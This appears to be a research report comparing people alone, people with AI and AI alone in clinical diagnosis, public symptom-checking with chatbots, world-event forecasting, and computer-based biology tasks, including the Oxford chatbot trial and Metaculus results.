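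The study compared clinicians with and without the tool but had no AI-alone arm. Adding one would have been hard because the software relies on what a clinician has recorded and can't examine patients. The result therefore measures augmentation over the whole visit, but doesn't show whether the AI, given the clinicians' notes, would have made better decisions than they did.

Simulated consultations are more realistic than written cases but less realistic than work in clinics. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of 140 consultations with AI and 65% of 120 without it. So AI can help when a doctor has to gather information as well as interpret it.

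### The case for AI alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that doctors will soon make AI care worse. In their view, AI already matches or beats doctors at five mental tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They say that where AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, it also beats the two together, so a doctor who steps in to correct the AI will probably lower its performance.

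*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (Medical Economics, 2026) sets out two proposed reasons why doctors could make AI perform worse. People tend to override advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate, and experts do this most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it, and researchers have already seen this in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. The argument draws partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' 106 experiments and partly on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies.

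Much of their other evidence compares AI with doctors who don't have it. For example, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator worked on 56 difficult cases within an $8,000 budget. It reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. But those doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, whereas the control group in the 2023 trial could use Google. Few doctors would work on a difficult case without such help, so the comparison probably exaggerates the AI's lead over ordinary practice.

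The argument is about doctors *with* AI, so a fairer comparison with unassisted doctors wouldn't settle it. Of the eight studies listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, only three tested assisted doctors, and all three are in the table above. In all three, the doctor added nothing to the AI's score, as Emanuel and colleagues claim, but in the treatment trial there was no clear loss either. The 52-study review also seems less one-sided than the article implies. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes what is presumably the same review as finding that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

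In Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment, the AI beat most of the radiologists, and working together brought no average gain. This doesn't fit well with Emanuel and colleagues' argument. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration* (2026), they treat radiology as the one field where people and AI work best together, because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten radiologists.

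Two of the four authors also stand to profit if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a reason to check their choice of studies carefully, but it does not affect trials that other people ran.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which has an interest in the outcome because it represents US doctors, rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop, and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). On LinkedIn, he conceded that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, "but medicine is not a collection of tasks" (The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*).

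Whyte's point limits how much of a doctor's job an AI could take over, but it doesn't show that a doctor improves the AI's answer on any particular task. The trials so far have found little evidence of such improvement.

A more damaging objection is that nearly all the evidence comes from simulated cases. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol raised this objection and that Emanuel granted few of the studies took place in real-world care. Whoever writes a case has already picked out the relevant facts. Picking them out is much of the difficulty in practice, both for doctors and for patients who ask chatbots about their own symptoms.

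Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge a few contrary studies since 2024, in which doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with unusual features. They dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a larger review, covering 4,609 studies, in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The use of older models may explain some of these results, but it doesn't obviously explain why the models won less often on more realistic tasks.

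AI can still diagnose more accurately than doctors when both work from real records. In a 2026 study in *Science* (also listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*), OpenAI's o1 model gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 emergency room cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors. Adam Rodman, who worked on the 2023 trial, told Narang (2026) that the result confirms the models' diagnostic ability on real clinical data but doesn't mean that deploying them would improve care. Emergency doctors often have to decide whom to treat first and where to send patients before anyone has a firm diagnosis.

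## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

Unlike doctors, most people who ask a chatbot about their health aren't very good at telling which symptoms matter or judging a list of possible diagnoses. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI advises patients on seeking care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

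The most detailed evidence on how well chatbots help people assess their symptoms comes from a University of Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). People with a chatbot were worse at working out what might be wrong than people without one, although the same chatbots were nearly always right when tested alone.

### The Oxford trial

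The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, revising each until they agreed on what the patient should do. Every scenario gave symptoms, medical history and some details of the patient's life, including irrelevant facts. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, then listed the conditions worth considering, and their combined lists became the answer key.

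Participants imagined that the scenario was happening to them. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering), or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. To get the AI-alone scores, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

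| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 47% | under 34.5% | 94.9% | below −12.5 | below −60.4 |
| Choosing the level of care | about 43% | under 44.2% | 56.3% | about 0 | below −12.1 |

The AI-alone scores are averages for the three models. For naming conditions, the journal article reports only that the control group's odds of being right were 1.76 times the assisted group's. The 47% figure comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and is consistent with that ratio if about a third of the assisted answers were right.

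People using the AI were worse at naming conditions than either the AI alone or people without it. The AI made no significant difference to the level of care people chose, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The models' 94.9% may overstate their advantage over participants. An answer counted as right if any condition listed matched the key, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so the models may have gained from giving longer lists. The models also received a complete description written by doctors, which no chatbot gets from a patient at home. Unlike a chess player, who can let the engine play alone, a patient has to stay involved because somebody must describe the symptoms.

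### Where the right answers got lost

When participants described the symptoms themselves, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average is about 69%, so performance fell by roughly 26 percentage points by the time the model made its suggestions, and by at least another 34 points between those suggestions and the participant's final answer.

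Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong at the first stage. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

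A single fact can change a chatbot's advice about symptoms. Bean and colleagues report that two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache. He has a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

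Bean and colleagues present this as a model giving opposite advice on very similar messages. The biostatistician Lumley (2026) puts more weight on the missing fact, noting that doctors have to learn what to ask people without medical training. Both readings are reasonable, because the sudden onset was an important clue, but even without it, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light should have suggested meningitis, which was also on the doctors' list for this scenario.

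*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients say and what a model needs the "preformulation gap." Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which often provides most of what they need for a diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases.

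The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the participant provided more details. In another, the model recommended that a participant in Britain call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

At the second stage, participants had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of participants named one in their final answer. The reviewer in the worked example at the start of this report did much better, keeping 85% of the AI's right answers.

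Some participants seem to have judged the advice by its tone. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident." But untrained participants sometimes caught mistakes. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Testing 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the result. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but a model's score on a topic had little relation to how well people did with that model on the matching scenario. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. An exam question states the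 relevant facts and lists the possible answers, which removes much of the difficulty at both stages.

The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, prompted to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They were also far too consistent, with 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario producing either ten right answers out of ten on the level of care or none.

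The simulation made the task easier and also failed to show which scenarios real people would find hard, so researchers can't correct for it just by lowering all the scores. On the level of care, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher in scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. On naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

Simulated users cause similar problems outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform, which raised the success rates of the AI agents they dealt with. But in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), testing with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones.

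### Newer models and real symptoms

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, but their age matters less than it may seem for naming conditions, because they already scored 94.9% when they had all the facts. A newer model could reduce the gap between its score alone and its users' score mainly by getting more information out of people or by making its answer easier to use. Better medical judgment could help more with choosing the level of care, which the models alone got right only 56.3% of the time.

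In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, members of the Oxford team have replied that studies of newer models show the same problems. The evidence for this is mixed. According to *CARE-Bench*, a 2026 study found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. But the study used written cases without real users, so it did not test whether people have become better at using the AI.

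The newest models seem to cope well with different ways of talking, though that won't help when a patient leaves out a symptom. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested several of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and found that a patient's style of speech didn't change the diagnosis.

Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. They earned £2.25 for reading about someone else's symptoms, and some may have skimmed. A person whose own headache began suddenly is unlikely to forget that. But real patients may be frightened, and they don't have a page listing all the relevant facts. It's hard to say which effect is larger, but *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found missing context there too, along with leading questions that can encourage a model to agree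 with the user.

### Chatbots that ask questions

If missing information is the problem, the chatbot could ask for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information by asking either standard medical questions or questions the AI chose itself.

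The researchers checked whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one a participant reported getting from a health professional. The versions that asked standard questions included it 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions included it 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, these four versions were 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. The AI was also more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations.

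This is good evidence that asking questions reduces the loss at the first stage. It doesn't show what happens at the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. The closest comparison in the Oxford trial is the 69% of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, not the final score of under 34.5%.

Other recent studies have similar limits. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that 130 people with their own health questions preferred a chatbot that asked for context, but it measured their satisfaction, not whether they reached the right answer. In a study of 98 patients at a Boston clinic, the AI's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases (Hits Radio, *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*). But the study had no comparison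 group, and doctors watched every chat and corrected or added to as many as six of them (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026).

In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarized by Xi (2026) for 2 Minute Medicine, people were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health care after using an AI platform built to assess symptoms. Users can probably make fewer mistakes with a tool designed for this one purpose than with an open-ended chat.

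Two registered trials come closer to repeating the Oxford comparison, though neither registry entry gives results. One, in China, aimed to recruit 6,360 people to use either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and also tested AI models alone and 33 doctors on the same cases, according to a copy of the entry on Syfrah (2025). This design could measure both augmentation and synergy. Its exclusion rule may favor the chatbot, because the researchers excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finished in under three. The other trial, listed in Tundra Space's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, tests whether three minutes of training helps people who use ChatGPT or Gemini. It was due to finish in July 2026.

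So the gap has probably narrowed where chatbots ask good questions, but it isn't clear how much better people have become at using the answers.

### Why untrained users matter for misuse trials

Like these patients, novices in a misuse trial may not know which details the model needs or which of its suggested approaches to trust. A low score could then mean that the model lacked the knowledge, or that it had the knowledge but the participant couldn't draw it out or recognize it. The second case is much less reassuring, because an agent that gathers its own information and acts on its own conclusions doesn't depend on a novice.

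A determined attacker might also do better than someone paid £2.25 to spend a few minutes on an imaginary illness. They could practice for months, or paste in whole documents without knowing which parts matter. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study did better with AI than without it, so using AI doesn't always lower novices' performance. Evaluators have to measure the loss for each task, and the Oxford results suggest that simulated novices would be a poor way to do it.

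## Forecasting world events

In forecasting, unlike in tests based on written cases, neither a person nor an AI can have seen the answer beforehand, because nobody knows it yet. In a 2023 trial, ordinary people forecast better with help from a chatbot. By late 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people, so it's no longer obvious that a person should have the final say. One alternative is to use a formula to average the person's forecast with the AI's.

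### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

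Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they exaggerate and say 100%. Scores are only comparable on the same questions, because some events are much harder to predict than others. Since lower is better, augmentation and synergy are positive here when the assisted person's score is lower than the score it is compared with.

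### Two chatbots, one of them built to mislead

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 online participants in November 2023 to forecast six numbers, including how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and how many rubles a dollar would buy at the end of the year. Because the forecasts were quantities rather than probabilities, the researchers used the distance between forecast and truth instead of the Brier score, and rescaled it so that they could average across questions.

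Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which had no internet access. The researchers prompted one group's model to follow the habits of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They prompted the other group's model to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group had an older, weaker chatbot with instructions not to forecast.

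The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the overconfident one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistant groups could be due to chance. But when asked for forecasts directly, the good assistant was closer to the truth than the overconfident one on all six questions. On the migration question, its forecast was 20% too high, while the overconfident assistant's was 471% too high.

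One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power), accounts for part of this. Some participants may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. People with the overconfident assistant gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, but they decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

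A biased assistant still improved people's forecasts by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made participants think harder. A simpler explanation may be that people who know nothing about a quantity can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, while even a biased chatbot will often give a number of roughly the right size. On some questions, the groups' results differed by up to a factor of a thousand before the researchers trimmed extreme answers.

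The trial had no proper AI-alone arm. The researchers published each assistant's direct forecasts as percentage errors and didn't grade them the same way as participants' answers, so synergy can't be calculated. The trial doesn't quite measure augmentation either, because the control group also had a chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that people with no chatbot might have done better than any of the groups, though they think this is unlikely.

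They also warned that the benefit of involving a person might be temporary, as it was in chess. In an earlier tournament in 2023, GPT-4 on its own hadn't significantly outperformed random guessing, so the person was probably still contributing a lot.

### AI alone against the best people

The clearest evidence of change comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters ("Pros") on the same questions, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Instead of the Brier score, the tournaments use one that is zero when the teams do equally well and negative when the Pros win. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for each season.

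| Tournament | Bot team's score against Pros | Statistically clear win for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress over the first four tournaments and then nearly closed the gap with the Pros. Either team could be somewhat better, since the 95% confidence interval for the spring result, based on 99 questions, runs from −4.87 to +2.37. The best individual forecasters are still human. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer.

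Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete against individual people. On August 20, 2026, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten positions, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now thinks they are close, but also works with a company that makes one of the bots.

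ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, provides similar evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including entries from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's entry was also the first named system to rank above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events and require more judgment than extending a data series.

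However, the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute itself says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

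Market prices are harder to beat. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of many language models had about twice the Brier score of the market. Earlier work found such averages as accurate as a human crowd, but the people in that crowd each answered once, without seeing anyone else's forecast. Traders watch the price, respond to each other and can profit from correcting a mistake.

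ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price on some questions, so a system can do well on those by copying the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 11, and none had reliably beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. That fits most of this evidence, if "top humans" means individuals or small teams rather than a busy market. It's less clear how well AI does on other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

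### People revising AI forecasts

A person might still improve the forecasts of an AI that forecasts as well as they do. The most direct test so far is a small pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). Students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each person entered their own forecast. Some teams worked with one of four AI models, and the models also answered all the questions alone.

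Ming sorted the people who had AI help into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the AI's answer, "validators" used the AI to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning both its reasoning and their own.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
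| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 assisted people scored about 0.136 on average, only 0.011 better than people alone and 0.081 worse than the AI alone. Augmentation was therefore slight, and synergy was strongly negative. The validators, who most resemble the usual idea of a human in the loop, would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The cyborgs beat all four models but did slightly worse than the market.

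The three groups are a weak basis for advice on how to use AI. Ming didn't assign people to them, and the cyborgs also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any method. Two of the groups had only nine people each, and teammates' forecasts weren't independent. Automators supposedly adopted the AI's answers but had almost twice its error. Ming also excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, which suggests a scoring mistake because a squared number can't be negative. The overall average is more useful because it doesn't depend on how Ming sorted people, but it also needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

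Businesses have also tested having people adjust AI sales forecasts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail field experiment that varied how much people and AI worked together. Fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast period was short. None of this research tests the case that now matters most, in which superforecasters revise the forecasts of a system as accurate as they are.

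### Averaging the two forecasts

A person who revises an AI's forecast has to judge when it is wrong, and the break-even formula shows that this becomes harder as AI improves. Averaging doesn't require that judgment, because the person and the AI forecast separately and a formula combines their forecasts.

Suppose two events both happen. In the table, a person is unsure about the first and confident that the second will happen. Two AIs have the same Brier score, but one makes its larger error on the second event, while the other makes it on the first, as the person does.

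| Forecaster | First event | Second event | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 90% | 0.130 |
| AI with different errors | 90% | 60% | 0.085 |
| Average of that AI and the person | 70% | 75% | 0.076 |
| AI with similar errors | 60% | 90% | 0.085 |
| Average of that AI and the person | 55% | 90% | 0.106 |

The first average beats both the person and the AI, which is positive synergy, although the person is clearly the weaker forecaster. The second average is worse than the AI alone. A little algebra gives the general rule:

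Brier score of the average = (person's score + AI's score) / 2 − *G* / 4

*G* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. For the AI with different errors, the gaps are 40 and 30 percentage points, so *G* is (0.16 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.125. For the other AI, *G* is 0.005. An equally weighted average beats the better forecaster if *G* is more than twice the difference between their scores, so the threshold here is 2 × 0.045 = 0.09. If the better forecaster can have more weight, some mixture beats the better forecaster whenever *G* is larger than the difference itself.

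A weak forecaster whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the others say, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Abels and Lenaerts found in 2025 that mixed groups of people and language models outperformed groups of either alone. The language models were individually more accurate, but the people's answers were more varied.

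Two studies that combined AI forecasts with market prices had different results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents research each question separately, and another agent investigates their disagreements. A final correction then pushes the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about two-thirds of the weight on the market, beat both with a score of 0.106.

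*ForecastGym* (2026) found no such gain a year later with four language models. Their average forecast scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176, where lower is better. An equal mixture of the two scored 0.189, and a mixture with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone.

The formula helps explain the difference. The published scores imply that *G* was about 0.044 in Alur and colleagues' study and 0.034 in *ForecastGym*, so the AI disagreed with the market by similar amounts in both. But Bridgewater's system was only 0.015 behind the market, while the four models were 0.043 behind. Because that second gap is larger than *G* in *ForecastGym*, giving the models any weight could not have improved on the market's score.

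The market can also be less accurate than the AI, and combining their forecasts can then make the result worse. On an easier set of 76 questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, where lower is better. The weighted average of the two scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from a contest to predict which new ventures would succeed, in which combining the best human expert with the best AI was also less accurate than using the AI alone.

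These market results are only indirect evidence about people. A price combines the views of many traders, some of whom presumably use AI themselves. One person's forecast will usually be less accurate. A person also has to add more than another AI forecast would, since that costs very little. Alur and colleagues improved their agents' score from 0.118 to 0.114 on one set of questions just by averaging ten runs. More forecasts don't always help, though. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

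It is unclear how much human and AI errors differ. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between people's errors and GPT-5's on ForecastBench questions. Adding GPT-5's forecasts to recalibrated human forecasts did not improve on the human forecasts alone. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.50 but barely changed the combined score.

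Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, everyone's forecast will have been too low. The scores behind the 0.96 figure are also strange. Before recalibration, the average squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, both far worse than always answering 50%. Alur and colleagues report about 0.145 for members of the public on ForecastBench, so Byun and Wilder's data may include unusual questions or a processing error.

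Byun and Wilder's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those numbers. Someone who knows how accurate an AI is can gain from any new information in its forecast, because they can work out how much weight to give it. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of improving on their own forecast only under stricter conditions, such as when the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from them. New models arrive so often that a forecaster may have few resolved questions from which to learn the right weight.

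Averaging also works only for answers that have a midpoint, such as probabilities. Two experimental plans or two pieces of code usually have no sensible average, so a person or an AI still has to choose between them.

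## Biology tasks on a computer, with the AI also tested alone

Two trials have measured how well people do biology tasks with AI, and both also tested AI alone on the same tasks. In one, novices usually scored well below the best AI model, even when they could use it. In the other, trained biologists using an AI did about as well as the same AI working as an agent. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the trials cover knowledge and planning but not laboratory work.

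### Novices on eight tests

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of novices. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results in both conditions. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly chose who would have AI.

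The tasks came from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many questions to 13 hours for a virology design task. People with AI could switch between several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This is more realistic than a single model, since a real attacker could also compare answers.

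AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself slightly more than tripled, which is still a large improvement.

Both percentages are low partly because the marking was strict. On three of the benchmarks, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000.

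The table shows the scores that Zhang and colleagues discuss in their text. Some AI-alone scores are for the best model on that benchmark, and others are averages across models.

| Benchmark | Novice alone | Novice with AI | Expert without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
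| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 (best) |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | – | 0.211 (best), 0.107 (average) |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

The molecular biology test matters most for judging risk. Novices with AI scored below the experts, so anyone who tested only people would have concluded that AI couldn't bring a novice up to expert level on these questions. But the best AI alone scored far above the experts. Synergy was −0.239 on this test and −0.183 on LAB-Bench.

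The molecular biology result is unlikely to be due to chance. The test used only 40 questions, but the 24-point gap is more than three times the standard error expected from that many answers. The bigger worry is that the assisted answers all came from the same ten people, and another ten might have used AI better or worse.

The comparison with the best model slightly favors the AI, because the researchers identified that model only after seeing the scores. On the human pathogen test, novices with AI scored almost exactly the same as the average model. But an attacker could run the same kind of test on harmless questions before choosing a model, so the best score is probably more relevant.

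The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while novices could take up to an hour and a half on most of the multiple-choice benchmarks. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the experts might have won more of them with equal time.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the virology design task

There seems to be positive synergy on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with an AI is especially valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks.

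The data are too limited to support this. The study used only 18 questions from the exam, so a score of 0.278 is probably five right answers, and 0.211 would be about four. Some participants found exam questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this benchmark early. People also had up to four hours per question and could search the web, while the AI answered from a single prompt. The extra time and information could explain the one-question difference even if human judgment contributed nothing.

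The virology design task was the only benchmark on which AI didn't help novices. They scored 0.534 with it and 0.582 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. All participants received the key scientific paper for the task at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this left less for the AI to do, because participants had to read a paper rather than search the literature.

Novices with AI also outscored the average AI working alone on this task, but that comparison is weak evidence about ability. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal counted as a zero, so the AI-alone score reflected refusals as well as knowledge. The researchers had also accidentally left a required item out of the instructions for people, so they graded one part of the task on seven criteria for people and ten for the AI.

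### Why the novices lost so much of the AI's advantage

Zhang and colleagues think that novices relied on the AI too little. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check its output at least once, and 52% expressed uncertainty about which model's answer to believe. People who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Deferring may not have caused the higher scores, since people may defer more on questions where the AI gives a clear and correct answer.

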